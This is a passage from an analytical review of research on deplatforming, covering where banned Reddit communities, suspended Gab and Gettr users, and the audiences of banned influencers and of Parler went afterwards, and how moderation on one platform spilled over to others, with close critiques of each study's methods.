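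Monti and colleagues think the QAnon community survived better on Voat than r/fatpeoplehate did because its beliefs were part of its members' identity. QAnon followers also rebuilt 16.7% of their old connections (pairs of people who had commented on the same post), which is more than expected by chance. Members of r/fatpeoplehate rebuilt 9.4%, no more than expected by chance. But Voat was tiny when r/fatpeoplehate was banned in 2015, and by the QAnon ban in 2018 it already had more users and several QAnon communities. With only one community of each type, the study cannot separate the effect of belief from the effect of these changes to Voat.

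The Voat communities that matched banned subreddits had very different levels of activity before the bans. In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) counted posts and comments in these communities for 90 days before and after each ban. The count rose from 180 to 46,750 for r/fatpeoplehate and from 3,727 to 36,051 for r/GreatAwakening. It also rose from 369 to 2,048 for r/CringeAnarchy, which Reddit banned in April 2019, but that increase began before the ban.

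Ahmed also found that talk about moving is not a good sign of actual movement. In the r/fatpeoplehate community on Voat, the share of messages about moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6% as activity surged. The number of such messages must have risen, from about 7 to about 260, but the newcomers mostly talked about other things. A keyword search for these messages found only 13% of those that a human reader identified, and about 80% of its matches were wrong.

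Banned Reddit communities also settled in different parts of Voat. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) found that loosely organised communities spread into general forums, while groups with a shared ideology stayed mostly in their own. This fits Monti and colleagues' observation that r/fatpeoplehate members also joined gaming and technology forums, while r/GreatAwakening members preferred conspiracy forums.

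Voat ran out of money and closed on 25 December 2020, giving its users less than four days' notice. Many said they would open accounts on Poal, another site modelled on Reddit, according to *Waiting for Q* (2023), which follows the QAnon users among them. The 2025 and 2026 studies therefore apply new methods to a site that no longer exists, and today's banned communities may behave differently.

### Who moves, and why

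In the summer of 2015, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, and moderators later protested the dismissal of an employee. Many users said they would leave. In *User Migration in Online Social Networks*, Newell, Jurgens and colleagues (2016) linked Reddit accounts to accounts with the same or very similar unusual names on four alternative platforms, including Voat. They estimated that at least 60% of the links were correct.

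Of the 18,296 people they linked and classified, 1,570 (9%) were "migrants", who posted more on the alternatives than on Reddit for at least two weeks. Another 6,396 (35%) were "dual citizens", who kept using an alternative without consistently preferring it. The other 10,330 (56%) were "tourists", who posted on an alternative in one burst and never came back. The total number of posts and comments on Reddit barely changed.

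Newell and colleagues also analysed 2,987 comments and 267 survey responses. Reddit's administration, particularly its approach to freedom of speech, was the strongest factor driving users away, and Voat appealed to people on that issue. Users most often said they preferred Reddit for its unusual content, especially the small, specialised forums that only a very large site can sustain. A ban does not remove that attraction for people who also follow, say, a forum about an obscure hobby.

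Migrants to Voat posted 82% more there than they had on Reddit, which seems to conflict with the fall among traced members of r/The_Donald and r/Incels. The increase follows partly from the definition of migrants, which included only people who became very active on an alternative platform. Dual citizens posted 75% less on Voat than they had on Reddit, and tourists posted 97% less.

In *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) studied which members of r/The_Donald and r/fatpeoplehate moved to a new site when their community lost its Reddit forum. Members were more likely to post on the new site if their earlier Reddit posts were more toxic or more emotional, if they had used a narrower range of forums, and if they had written more like the rest of the community. For an r/The_Donald member, a 20% higher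 toxicity score made moving about 8% more likely. Anger and anxiety made no detectable difference.

Among people who moved to the new site, having already talked with people there strongly predicted that they would also keep using Reddit, as did having varied interests. Those earlier conversations did not predict whether someone would move. Russo and colleagues tracked people by username, so they counted anyone who moved under a new name as having stayed behind.

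*The Great Ban* (2024) found that the users who left Reddit after the June 2020 bans had been the most toxic group. The median toxicity of those who stayed fell after the bans, but among the minority whose toxicity changed sharply, the vast majority became more toxic. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites a figure of about 15% for the share of affected users who left for good. Some of them would have left anyway, since Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that members of the banned forums were no more likely to leave than other users.

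Because the more toxic members are likelier to move, selection is also the main difficulty in judging studies of suspended accounts.

### Suspended users on Gab and Gettr

Gab is a social network that opened in 2016 and advertises its lack of moderation. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) searched 29 million Gab posts from 2016 to 2018 for users whose names matched suspended accounts on Twitter or Reddit. A classifier then judged whether the same person ran both accounts. It accepted 3,074 pairs for Twitter and 5,216 for Reddit.

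About 59% of the Twitter users whose dates the researchers could compare, and 76% of the Reddit users, opened their Gab account after their last known activity on the old platform. Both groups posted more often on Gab than they had before. Former Reddit users became more toxic there. Among former Twitter users, about 60% became slightly less toxic and about 20% became much more toxic. Former Twitter users had an average of 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab.

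The study by Ali and colleagues is weak evidence that bans make users worse, though many people cite it for that claim. They started from Gab and searched backwards, so their sample omits everyone who gave up after a suspension. They had no comparison group and did not know why the platforms had suspended the accounts.

The Twitter data are especially thin. Twitter's terms require researchers to delete the tweets of suspended accounts, so Ali and colleagues relied on public archives. They recovered about a million tweets from 4,790 accounts, or about 200 per account, although the suspended users had posted 51,443 times on average. An archive that misses most tweets can understate how active people were before their suspension. The Reddit records were more complete, so the results for former Reddit users deserve more weight. Archive gaps can't explain such a large fall in followers, but a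 new account always starts with none.

Gettr is a Twitter-like service that Donald Trump's former team launched in July 2021. For *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) collected 15 million Gettr posts and 12 million tweets from about the first ten months after Gettr's launch. They compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts.

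On an average day, 53% of the group banned from Twitter posted on Gettr, compared with 10% of those who still had Twitter. Both groups wrote about similar subjects for the same far-right audience, so losing Twitter is the most likely reason for the difference. Those who still had Twitter preferred it, with 69% active there on an average day. If the banned users would otherwise have been as active on Twitter, Gettr replaced most but not all of that activity.

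The podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr on 2 January 2022, bringing in a wave of new users, then criticised the site and left after ten days. Many users who could return to Twitter stopped using Gettr, but users banned from Twitter who had been on Gettr since July 2021 left no faster than before.

Mekacher and colleagues found little sign that Gettr made people more toxic. On Perspective's toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the median Gettr post scored 0.05 for banned users and 0.04 for the comparison group, and scores did not rise meaningfully the longer people used the site. The comparison group was more toxic on Twitter, at 0.09, and its most toxic tweets tended to mention accounts its members often quoted but rarely reposted, such as those of Democratic politicians. Hardly any such opponents were on Gettr.

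The study cannot show how the ban affected the banned users' own language, because the researchers had no access to those users' old tweets. It also covers only verified accounts, many of them public figures, who may write more carefully than ordinary users.

### Do bans radicalise people?

In *Banned*, Mitts (2021) designed a difference-in-differences comparison to test whether bans radicalise people. She identified 30,444 Gab users who also had Twitter accounts and checked regularly whether Twitter had suspended them. Twitter suspended 2,200 of them between September 2020 and February 2021. Only 745 of those, about a third, posted on Gab during the study, even though all of them already had accounts there.

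Mitts scored those 745 users' Gab posts on a hate index from 0 to 10. The average was 2.62 before the suspension and about 17% higher in the 90 days after it. But hate speech was rising across Gab in those months, so Mitts also compared the suspended users with users who had kept their Twitter accounts. The table shows how much more the suspended users' scores rose, compared first with all of those users and then with a group that had posted similar amounts of hate on Gab.

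| Period after suspension | Extra rise relative to all users with Twitter accounts | Extra rise relative to similar users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 30 days | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 90 days | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.30 (borderline) |

These results are evidence of a modest effect that weakened within three months. The 90-day figures are averages over the whole period, so the difference in the later weeks was probably smaller than those averages.

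News events may account for part of the effect Mitts found. Mitts gave the comparison users random "suspension" dates, but many of the real suspensions came in two waves, in late September 2020 and just after the attack on the US Capitol. Hate speech increased across Gab after the attack. Unless the random dates cluster in the same weeks, some of that increase would look like an effect of the suspensions.

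People who had divided their posts between Twitter and Gab may also have simply moved the Twitter share to Gab. In a later summary written with the political scientist Jack Snyder, Mitts reported that suspended users wrote more than three times as many hateful posts on Gab as before, while similar users did not change. If the number of hateful posts tripled while the average score rose by less than a fifth, most of the increase probably came from users posting more. This displacement can happen without any change in a person's views. The index could even count it as growing extremism, because QAnon hashtags weighed heavily in its measure of support for white supremacy, and QAnon accounts were a main target of the September suspensions.

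The timing of a change in toxicity also helps to distinguish between explanations. If people radicalise each other on a fringe platform, toxicity should rise the longer they stay, whereas if they are only taking advantage of looser rules, it should jump on arrival and then level off. On thedonald.win, toxicity jumped at the move and then drifted slightly down. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* attributes the jump to the loss of Reddit's moderation. There was no comparable rise over time on Gettr.

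Among the traced members of r/The_Donald, toxicity did not decline over time, and negative language grew steadily after the move. Mitts found no significant increase relative to similar users in the first two days, only from the first week onward. This delay is more consistent with the influence of a new social circle.

Bans probably make some people's language more hostile, especially when they end up on a site with few rules. But users of the forums Reddit banned in 2020 who stayed on Reddit wrote fewer slurs afterwards. The evidence that bans change what people believe is much weaker, since all these studies measure language.

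### Why Gab and Gettr gave different results

Ali and colleagues compared people's language on Gab with their language on the old platform, while Mekacher and colleagues compared banned and unbanned users on Gettr, then looked for change over time there. The first comparison would show a jump in hostility on arrival, but a search for change over time on the new site could miss it. The studies also used different Perspective scores, one for severe toxicity and the other for toxicity in general.

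Paudel, Blackburn and colleagues (2021) found in *An Early Look at the Gettr Social Network* that Gettr's average toxicity was rising but still lower than that of Gab or the anonymous forum 4chan. Mekacher and colleagues suggest that the destination may matter more than the ban itself. The lack of opponents on Gettr explains the contrast less convincingly, because Gab also caters to the far right.

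The two studies probably also looked at different kinds of people. Gettr's verified users included politicians and broadcasters with reputations and incomes to protect, while the Gab study included any suspended account whose owner had kept the same name. Researchers could separate the effect of the site from the effect of its users by following similar banned users to both sites, but neither study did this.

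## Where audiences go when a figure or a whole platform is removed

When a platform bans a popular figure, the followers keep their accounts. They can look for the figure elsewhere, follow someone similar or lose interest. Most of them rarely post, so researchers have used web searches, page views and browsing records to study them. These studies cover the audiences of banned influencers, of Donald Trump and of Parler, a platform that went offline. Interest in the influencers fell sharply, while Parler's users kept visiting fringe sites about as often as before.

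### Influencers

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*. They studied 165 bans of 101 people by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter between January 2016 and September 2021. They searched Reddit post titles for phrases such as "banned from", then checked each case against news reports.

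The researchers measured attention by Google searches for each person and views of the person's Wikipedia page. Google Trends, the public tool for search data, normally puts each result on its own scale from 0 to 100, so they used a calibration method to make the results for different people comparable. Both measures can register interest in someone who has moved to Gab or started a podcast, which a count of tweets would miss.

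The comparison group consisted of influencers whom platforms banned later. Tom Fitton, an American conservative activist, lost an account many months after the British far-right activist Jayda Fransen, so his figures help estimate what hers would have been without a ban. Attention jumped in the month of a ban and then declined. After 12 months, attention on Google was 63% lower than expected from the comparison group (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%), and Wikipedia views were 43% lower (24% to 57%).

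These averages give each person equal weight, however famous. A year before their bans, the most popular third averaged 12,977 Wikipedia views a day, and the rest averaged 100. Bans had a significantly stronger effect on the popular group, so the averages probably understate the total attention lost. The effect was also stronger for people banned over misinformation or platform manipulation, though only 23 of the 165 bans were for those reasons. In the journal version of the study, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) added that bans from several platforms reduced attention further.

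Attention was already rising in the month before a ban, probably because of the controversy that led to it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that such a controversy can only raise later attention, so the true effect of a ban must be at least as large as their estimate. But the estimate could still be too large, because the people in the comparison group were themselves banned later, and some may have been growing more famous in the meantime. The two groups followed similar trends until shortly before the bans, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

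About a third of the bans were temporary, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant difference between their effect and that of permanent bans. They suggest that people who get their accounts back may behave more carefully to avoid a harsher penalty, and they recommend that platforms consider temporary bans. However, the evidence for equal effects is weak. For attention on Google, the confidence interval for temporary bans relative to permanent ones runs from 46% less to 135% more. The researchers also did not separate bans of a week from bans of a month, so the result doesn't show how long a suspension should last.

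Searches and Wikipedia views measure public curiosity better than they measure devotion. Someone who listens to a banned broadcaster's show every morning has no need to look up the broadcaster on Wikipedia. The study is therefore good evidence that bans make influencers less prominent, but it could miss a small audience that followed them to a new site.

### A president

Twitter removed Trump's account, which had 88 million followers, on 8 January 2021. Wei and Yang examined how ordinary Twitter users reacted, using desktop browsing records from 1 January to 18 February. They left out 6 and 7 January, when the attack on the Capitol disrupted normal browsing. They could not check whether Twitter had suspended any of the 12,400 people in their sample, but estimated from other research that it had suspended fewer than 0.3% of active users that month.

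Twitter use did not change immediately after the ban. It had been rising by about 0.4% a day beforehand and fell by about 0.03% a day afterwards. Wei and Yang interpret this as a slight loss of engagement, but the earlier trend comes from only five days, 1 to 5 January, which included a public holiday and a weekend. They found a similar change when they ran the same test on YouTube, which had not yet banned Trump on 8 January. The Twitter ban is therefore a doubtful explanation for the decline.

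The evidence for a move toward alternative sites is stronger. Wei and Yang counted page views on 28 such sites, including social networks such as Gab and Telegram and news sites such as Breitbart. Page views rose by about 6% at the time of the ban, then declined. At the estimated rate of decline, the increase would have disappeared after about 39 days, just before the end of the study.

Most of this browsing seems to have added to people's Twitter use rather than replaced it. The researchers identified 2,926 people whose use of alternative sites rose suddenly, and they typically did not cut their use of Twitter. Of the two halves of migration, this was new use without non-use. A displacement ratio based on visits would make little sense here, because its denominator, the fall in Twitter visits, was close to zero.

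Wei and Yang also grouped people by the news sites they had visited in the first five days of January. Frequent readers of left-leaning news increased their Twitter use right after the ban, compared with people who read only neutral sources. Frequent readers of right-leaning news appeared to use Twitter less, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The clearest change among right-leaning readers was greater use of alternative social media. The share using it on an average day rose by 8.9 percentage points among people who had visited at least one page on the most right-wing news sites, and by 12.3 points among those who had read at least ten such pages. The gains went to Gab, BitChute, Rumble and MeWe. None of the alternative social networks was among the 30 sites that gained most among left-leaning readers.

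Right-leaning readers also visited alternative news sites less, including The Epoch Times and The Gateway Pundit. The share visiting such sites on a given day fell by 5.2 percentage points overall and by 12.3 points among the heavier readers. Wei and Yang suggest that Twitter's wider removals after 6 January had reduced the number of links to these sites. If so, moderation on a large platform can reduce the audience of a fringe site that depends on that platform for visitors, even while the audiences of other fringe sites grow.

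Twitter also removed about 70,000 other accounts that month, and Parler went offline on 11 January, three days after Trump's ban. Some of the new visitors to Gab and Rumble may have been displaced Parler users. Wei and Yang partly addressed this problem by comparing Twitter users with YouTube users in the few days before YouTube also banned Trump. The results were similar, so Parler's closure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

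Other data also show a broad rise in interest in Gab. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) covers the same weeks. In TRAILS's *Study Sheds Light on How Deplatforming After the Jan. 6 Riot Impacted the Larger Online Ecosystem*, Buntain said engagement with Gab increased consistently on Twitter, Reddit and in Google searches.

### A whole platform

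Parler opened in 2018 as a close copy of Twitter that promised to remove only illegal content. It grew rapidly after the November 2020 election and had about 2.3 million daily users by January 2021. After the attack on the Capitol, Apple and Google removed its app from their stores, and on 11 January Amazon stopped hosting it, which took the service offline.

In their 2023 study of the Parler shutdown, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used two panels of Americans who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their browsing, one on desktop computers and one on phones. They compared December 2020 with the period from 11 January to 25 February, when Parler returned with a new host. Total use of fringe platforms was higher during the shutdown than before it. But the attack on the Capitol may have drawn in people who had never used Parler, so the total does not show what Parler's users did.

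The researchers used a difference-in-differences design. The affected group had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December. The comparison group had spent less than three minutes on Parler but more than three on other fringe sites, which included Gab, Rumble, BitChute, Telegram, 4chan and MeWe. The researchers matched the groups on demographic traits and earlier activity, which left 135 Parler users and 265 comparison users on desktop, and 209 Parler users and 387 comparison users on mobile. They measured the chance that a person would visit a site on a given day.

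| Effect of the shutdown on the chance of a daily visit | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler (percentage points) | −7.4 | −17.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | −10.4 to −4.4 | −21.7 to −13.5 |
| Other fringe sites (percentage points) | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 5.9 to 15.9 | 10.2 to 21.7 |
| Rough displacement ratio | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The ratios in the last row suggest that other sites replaced roughly all of the lost activity, but they are imprecise. Combining the extreme ends of the confidence intervals, which exaggerates the uncertainty, gives ranges of about 0.6 to 3.6 on desktop and 0.5 to 1.6 on mobile.

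The ratios have another weakness, because someone can visit two sites on the same day, so the chance of visiting either one is not the sum of the two separate chances. Suppose that over ten days a person visits Parler on three days and Gab on three, including two days when they visit both. They visit a fringe site on four days in total. In the ten days after Parler closes, they visit Gab on four days. Parler visits have fallen by three days and Gab visits have risen by one, a ratio of 0.33, but the number of days on which the person visits a fringe site has not changed.

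Adding the two changes therefore leaves out the days on which people had used both Parler and another site. The sums are +3.5 points on desktop and −1.7 on mobile, and the true net effects should be somewhat higher. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also estimated the net effect directly, by counting any day with a visit to any fringe site, and found that it was small and not statistically significant. The panels included so few Parler users that the study could have missed a modest change in either direction.

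A daily visit is also a crude measure of exposure, because ten seconds on Gab counts as much as three hours. The shutdown could have affected the comparison group too, since its members were already using the sites that Parler's users moved to. If the newcomers made those sites livelier, the existing users may have visited more often, which would make the estimated rise on other fringe sites too small.

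A second study of the shutdown, *Content Moderation at the Infrastructure Layer* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and Tucker, 2022), used data on individuals' mobile phone use and found that a large fraction of Parler's users did not move to an alternative, which at first seems to conflict with the other study. Many fringe platforms gained users only briefly. The people who moved to Telegram were mostly heavy Parler users who had also consumed a lot of partisan media, and they saw more misinformation there than they had on Parler.

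The two findings can both be true, since an average can stay the same while individuals change a great deal. If 100 Parler users each visited a fringe site on two days out of ten, and 60 of them then stopped while the other 40 increased to five days, the average would still be two. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured the effect only until late February, so if the surges elsewhere faded after that, the displacement ratio over a full year would be lower.

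Parler never recovered its old user base after it returned, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Limits of Deplatforming* (2023), which summarises work by Agarwal and colleagues. It came back with stricter rules, and *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users' posts became less toxic afterwards, although users shared more links to questionable sources. Some users had left for Rumble, Gab and Telegram, so the change on Parler does not mean that the original community as a whole became milder.

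### Why the results differ

The results for the influencers and Parler differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The influencer study measured attention to the banned people, while the Parler study measured visits to a whole category of sites. Visits to Parler itself collapsed. An equivalent study of influencers would count attention to everyone with a similar message. If a follower of a banned conspiracy broadcaster switches to a different one, this appears as a loss of attention in Google searches for the first. Broniatowski and colleagues found that other right-wing communities gained a larger share of vaccine tweets after Trump's removal, which suggests that such switching could be substantial. No one has done such a study for the 101 influencers.

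The remaining explanations assume that at least some of the contrast is real. One is that Parler had good substitutes. In *Multihoming on Social Media Platforms*, Chellappa, Gomez and Zhang (2025) checked the usernames of all 13.27 million people who ever joined Parler against Twitter accounts. They found a match for 45.9%, and 92% of those had joined Twitter first. Events that drew attention to moderation, such as Twitter's first misinformation label on a Trump post, mainly increased sign-ups by people who already used Twitter. This suggests that many users came to Parler for its loose rules, which Gab and several other sites also offered.

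Parler users do not appear to have turned to Twitter as a substitute when Parler closed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant change in their visits to mainstream social media, even though many probably had accounts there. Direct evidence shows that people moved to other fringe sites, but researchers have not tested whether the availability of those sites explains why total activity held up. Testing this would require a case in which several fringe platforms went offline together. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a policy of acting against several platforms at once, but Apple, Google and Amazon later declined to act against Telegram as they had against Parler.

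This explanation also fits the finding that bans from several platforms reduce attention to an influencer more than a single ban does, since each ban removes another place to find the person. But platforms may be more likely to act together against people whose behaviour is worse or whose popularity is already fading, so the finding is not a clean test of the explanation.

Another possible reason is that an influencer's audience depends on one person. Parler users could find similar posts and arguments on many sites, but fans of Alex Jones have to go where he posts. Mekacher and colleagues point out that banned figures can keep drawing on their supporters through fringe platforms, but the supporters have to follow them there. Chellappa and colleagues found that endorsements of Parler by the commentators Candace Owens and Dan Bongino mainly brought in people who were new to this type of platform.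 Well-known people can therefore attract an audience to a site, but this is little evidence of how many existing followers will move with someone after a ban.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues offer a related conjecture in the influencer study. Many people on a large platform come across an influencer by chance, because a friend shares a clip or an algorithm recommends it. A ban ends those encounters, and most of these people will not seek out the influencer's content. Parler's users, by contrast, had already chosen to visit a fringe site and could choose another.

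The conjecture fits several other results. Bans had the greatest effect on influencers with large audiences, which probably included more casual viewers. The heaviest readers of right-wing news were the most likely to turn to alternative social media after Trump's ban, and heavy Parler users were the most likely to move to Telegram. But no study has tested the conjecture directly by following an influencer's casual and devoted viewers separately before and after a ban.

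The political moment may also have mattered. Parler closed five days after the attack on the Capitol, when its users had unusually strong reasons to seek out political content, while the influencer bans were spread over more than five years. The Parler study partly accounts for this because its comparison group also used fringe sites and lived through the same events, but it can't establish whether a shutdown in a quieter month would have had the same effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that Gab and 8kun, an anonymous message board, had also gone offline for a time after being associated with mass shootings. Those shutdowns followed crises too, so they would not answer the question either.

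## How moderation on one platform changes content on others

A spillover is the effect of one platform's action on a platform that took none. It can be beneficial, for example if people post a video less often on Reddit after YouTube stops recommending it, or harmful, for example if members of a group write more hostile posts on Twitter after Facebook closes the group. Real cases are rarely this simple, because large platforms often act against the same material at about the same time. There are few studies of spillovers, partly because datasets on moderation usually cover a single platform, as Cerulli and colleagues point out.

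### YouTube's demotion of conspiracy videos

The best evidence of a beneficial spillover comes from YouTube. On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending "borderline" videos and videos that could harmfully misinform people. The videos stayed on the site, where anyone with a link could still watch them. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) examined whether people then shared such videos less on Twitter and Reddit. The researchers collected about eight million YouTube links from a sample of tweets and from Reddit posts, from the four months on either side of the announcement.

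YouTube did not say which videos it had demoted, so the researchers assembled three groups of likely targets and a comparison group of mainstream news videos. They used an interrupted time series model to predict each group's daily shares from the total number of YouTube links that day and the group's shares the day before. The model also estimated two effects of the announcement, an immediate jump and a daily trend.

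| Videos | Daily trend on Twitter | Daily trend on Reddit | Immediate jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,752 videos that a classifier labelled as conspiracy content | −0.8% | −0.6% | none |
| About 41,000 videos from 69 politically extreme channels | −0.4% | −0.3% | none |
| About 86,000 videos from 80 conspiracy channels | none | none | +16% on Reddit |
| About 790,000 videos from 65 mainstream news channels | +0.2% | +0.1% | +10% on Reddit |

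Sharing of the labelled conspiracy videos fell by roughly 0.7% a day on average, which compounds to almost 60% over four months. Most of the decline came in April, around the time YouTube's recommendations of these videos dropped, which supports a link. The timing fits less well for the politically extreme channels, because YouTube's recommendations of their videos fell sharply in mid-February but sharing did not clearly fall until May.

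The list of conspiracy videos may also exaggerate the effect. It came from other researchers' daily records of YouTube's recommendations, so it omitted any new conspiracy video that YouTube never recommended. As YouTube recommended fewer of these videos, fewer new ones would have been added to the list, and shares of listed videos would have fallen even if people shared conspiracy videos as often as before. The researchers collected the conspiracy channels' videos directly, and sharing of those videos did not fall. The model also has no term for a trend before January, so its estimate of the announcement's effect could include a decline that had already begun.

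Buntain and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase in shares from conspiracy channels on Reddit. The channels may have switched to milder videos to stay within YouTube's rules, or YouTube may have filled the empty recommendation slots with other videos from the same channels. Either would mean that milder conspiracy content partly replaced the demoted videos. The study measured shares rather than views, so it cannot show how many people watched.

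Even with these weaknesses, the study gives no sign that demotion made people share the targeted videos more on other sites, which deletion can do. In May 2020, YouTube removed *Plandemic*, a film of false claims about vaccines and COVID-19. Tweets linking to the original video stopped, but for the rest of the month people shared copies reposted on YouTube and a version on BitChute, a video site with little moderation. Buntain and colleagues suggest that demotion might have avoided this, though the film was already spreading fast and there is no comparable case in which YouTube only demoted a film. But demotion is harder for users to detect or challenge than deletion. In a PsyPost article that TRAILS republished, Buntain noted that it can resemble "shadow banning", or secretly hiding someone's posts.

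### Facebook removals and Twitter posts

The clearest example of a harmful spillover involves vaccines. In *Removal of Anti-Vaccine Content Impacts Social Media Discourse*, Mitts, Pisharody and Shapiro (2022) followed 160 Facebook groups that discussed COVID-19 vaccines and recorded which ones Facebook removed between April and September 2021. In the month after a removal, Twitter users who had cited a removed group used 10% to 33% more anti-vaccine keywords on Twitter than users who had cited a group that survived.

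Twitter had not acted against these groups, although it was independently removing some COVID-19 misinformation. The comparison also accounts for vaccine news that affected everyone. But Facebook probably removed groups that were becoming more extreme, and people who cited them may have been becoming more extreme too. Some of the extra keywords may also have come from complaints about the removal. The result is good evidence of a short-term reaction, but a month is too short to show whether it lasted.

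Links may also shift to other platforms when one platform removes content. CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it* describes research that found more links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab after YouTube and Twitter began removing COVID-19 misinformation.

A third study shows how easily a message's popularity can be mistaken for a spillover. *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021) tracked Trump's political tweets from 1 November 2020 to 8 January 2021. There were 1,149 of them, according to *Despite warning labels, Trump's election misinformation tweets spread widely across social media* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021). Twitter put warning labels on some and blocked people from sharing or liking others. Blocking stopped the spread on Twitter, but people posted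 the blocked messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit more often than the labelled or untouched ones.

Anger at Twitter could explain this, but so could the messages' own appeal. The blocked tweets were already gaining retweets faster than the others in their first hour, usually before Twitter acted, so they would probably have done well elsewhere without the block. The study shows that messages blocked on Twitter still circulated widely on three other sites, but it doesn't show that the block increased their circulation.

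### Behaviour that returns to the enforcing platform

A ban can also affect the platform that imposed it. If Reddit closes a forum, a member might join its successor on another site, pick up harsher habits there and bring them back to other Reddit forums. This could undo some of the ban's benefit, though it is not strictly a spillover, because Reddit took the original action.

Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022), in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, looked for this pattern among former members of r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a forum for feminists who reject transgender identities. They found 1,478 people who posted at least five times on both Reddit and their community's new site under the same username after the ban. They matched each person to a former member with similar earlier toxicity, interests and connections within the community who seemed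 to have stayed only on Reddit. Both groups had lost their forum, so the comparison estimates the effect of using the new site, not of the ban.

The researchers measured how toxic each person's Reddit posts were and what share of them were in the 50 forums most similar to the banned one. The table shows how much more these measures rose among people who used both sites than among their matches. Toxicity is in points out of 100, the share of posts is in percentage points, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

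| Extra rise on Reddit | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: r/The_Donald | 2.3* | 1.7* | 3.0* | 6.6* |
| Toxicity: r/GenderCritical | 7.7* | 6.2* | 9.0* | 10.3* |
| Toxicity: r/Incels | 8.3* | 7.1* | 7.5* | 7.3* |
| Posts in similar forums: r/The_Donald | 3.7* | 2.5* | 7.8* | 8.2* |
| Posts in similar forums: r/GenderCritical | 2.0 | 4.2 | −3.1 | 3.2 |
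| Posts in similar forums: r/Incels | 4.3 | 11.9* | 8.2* | 18.3* |

Russo and colleagues conclude that the new sites made people behave worse on Reddit, but the timing supports this only in part. About 84% of the people who used both Reddit and the new site first posted on the new site between weeks 8 and 12. The gap in toxicity between these users and their matches had already opened in the first four weeks, when few of these users had posted on the new site. They may already have been reading it, or they may have been angrier about the ban than their matches were.

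The gap in toxicity never grew for r/Incels, and for r/The_Donald it grew mainly in weeks 13 to 16, which included the murder of George Floyd and the surge of activity on thedonald.win that followed. The move toward similar forums is better evidence, because the gap on that measure tripled among r/The_Donald members before the murder, in weeks 9 to 12, when most of them began posting on the new site.

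The effect on Reddit as a whole was probably small. The 1,016 r/The_Donald members who used both sites made up under 2% of the 61,569 members in the original sample. Others will have moved under new names, and the study would have counted them as Reddit-only users, so it probably underestimates the effect. The result is compatible with Di Lizia and Shevchenko's finding that users of the forums banned in 2020 wrote fewer slurs elsewhere on Reddit, because the average can improve even if a small group gets worse.

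Members of r/GenderCritical showed no reliable move toward similar forums. Russo and colleagues suggest these members had few such forums left to join, because Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at the same time, including two closely related ones. By contrast, r/Incels members could regroup in r/braincels, which was still open. If this explanation is right, a platform can limit the return of banned behaviour by closing related communities together.

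### The weeks after 6 January 2021

The removals that followed the attack on the US Capitol had mixed results across platforms. In their 2023 study of those weeks, Buntain and colleagues used three measures of interest in Gab, which all rose immediately. Links on Twitter rose by an estimated 52%, links on Reddit by 23% and Google searches by 57%. The increases on Twitter and Google then faded at a rate that would have erased them in about four months, while links on Reddit kept rising. Daily posts in the researchers' Gab sample rose from about 58,000 in the month before the attack to 129,000 in the month after, and were still at 74,000 in April.

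Hate speech also increased on Gab and remained high for months. The study could not establish whether existing users had become more hateful or hateful new users had joined. The classifier had a precision of 0.44 in testing, so more than half of the posts it flagged there were not hate speech.

In the week from 6 January, the share of Twitter posts containing hate speech terms was more than 50% above its earlier level of 6.9%. It stayed somewhat higher for two months, but this later increase was not statistically significant overall, although anti-Black terms remained about 15% more common. On Reddit, the share rose by almost 10% in the first week and then returned to normal.

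The riot was a cause of the removals and probably also changed what people wrote, so the removals may not explain these increases. The Twitter spike covers a week that began two days before the platform banned Trump. Many people will have used the terms to condemn the rioters, and a keyword count includes their posts. Gab also gained users from the Parler shutdown on 11 January, which followed a separate decision by Amazon.

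Buntain and colleagues included news coverage of each platform in their model of interest in Gab and treated 6 to 12 January as a separate period. Neither step can show what would have happened after the riot without the removals, and the researchers make no causal claim. Gab took no part in the removals, so its growth could be a harmful spillover, but these data cannot show how much of the growth was spillover. For Twitter, the figures show no clear drop in hate speech across the platform, although an average over all users could hide improvement among the removed accounts' followers.

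### Hate groups linked across platforms

While these studies look at particular interventions, Johnson, Leahy and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology*, mapped the links through which hateful material could move at any time. They started with known hate groups on Facebook and the Russian network VKontakte, and kept following links to other hate groups until they found no new ones.

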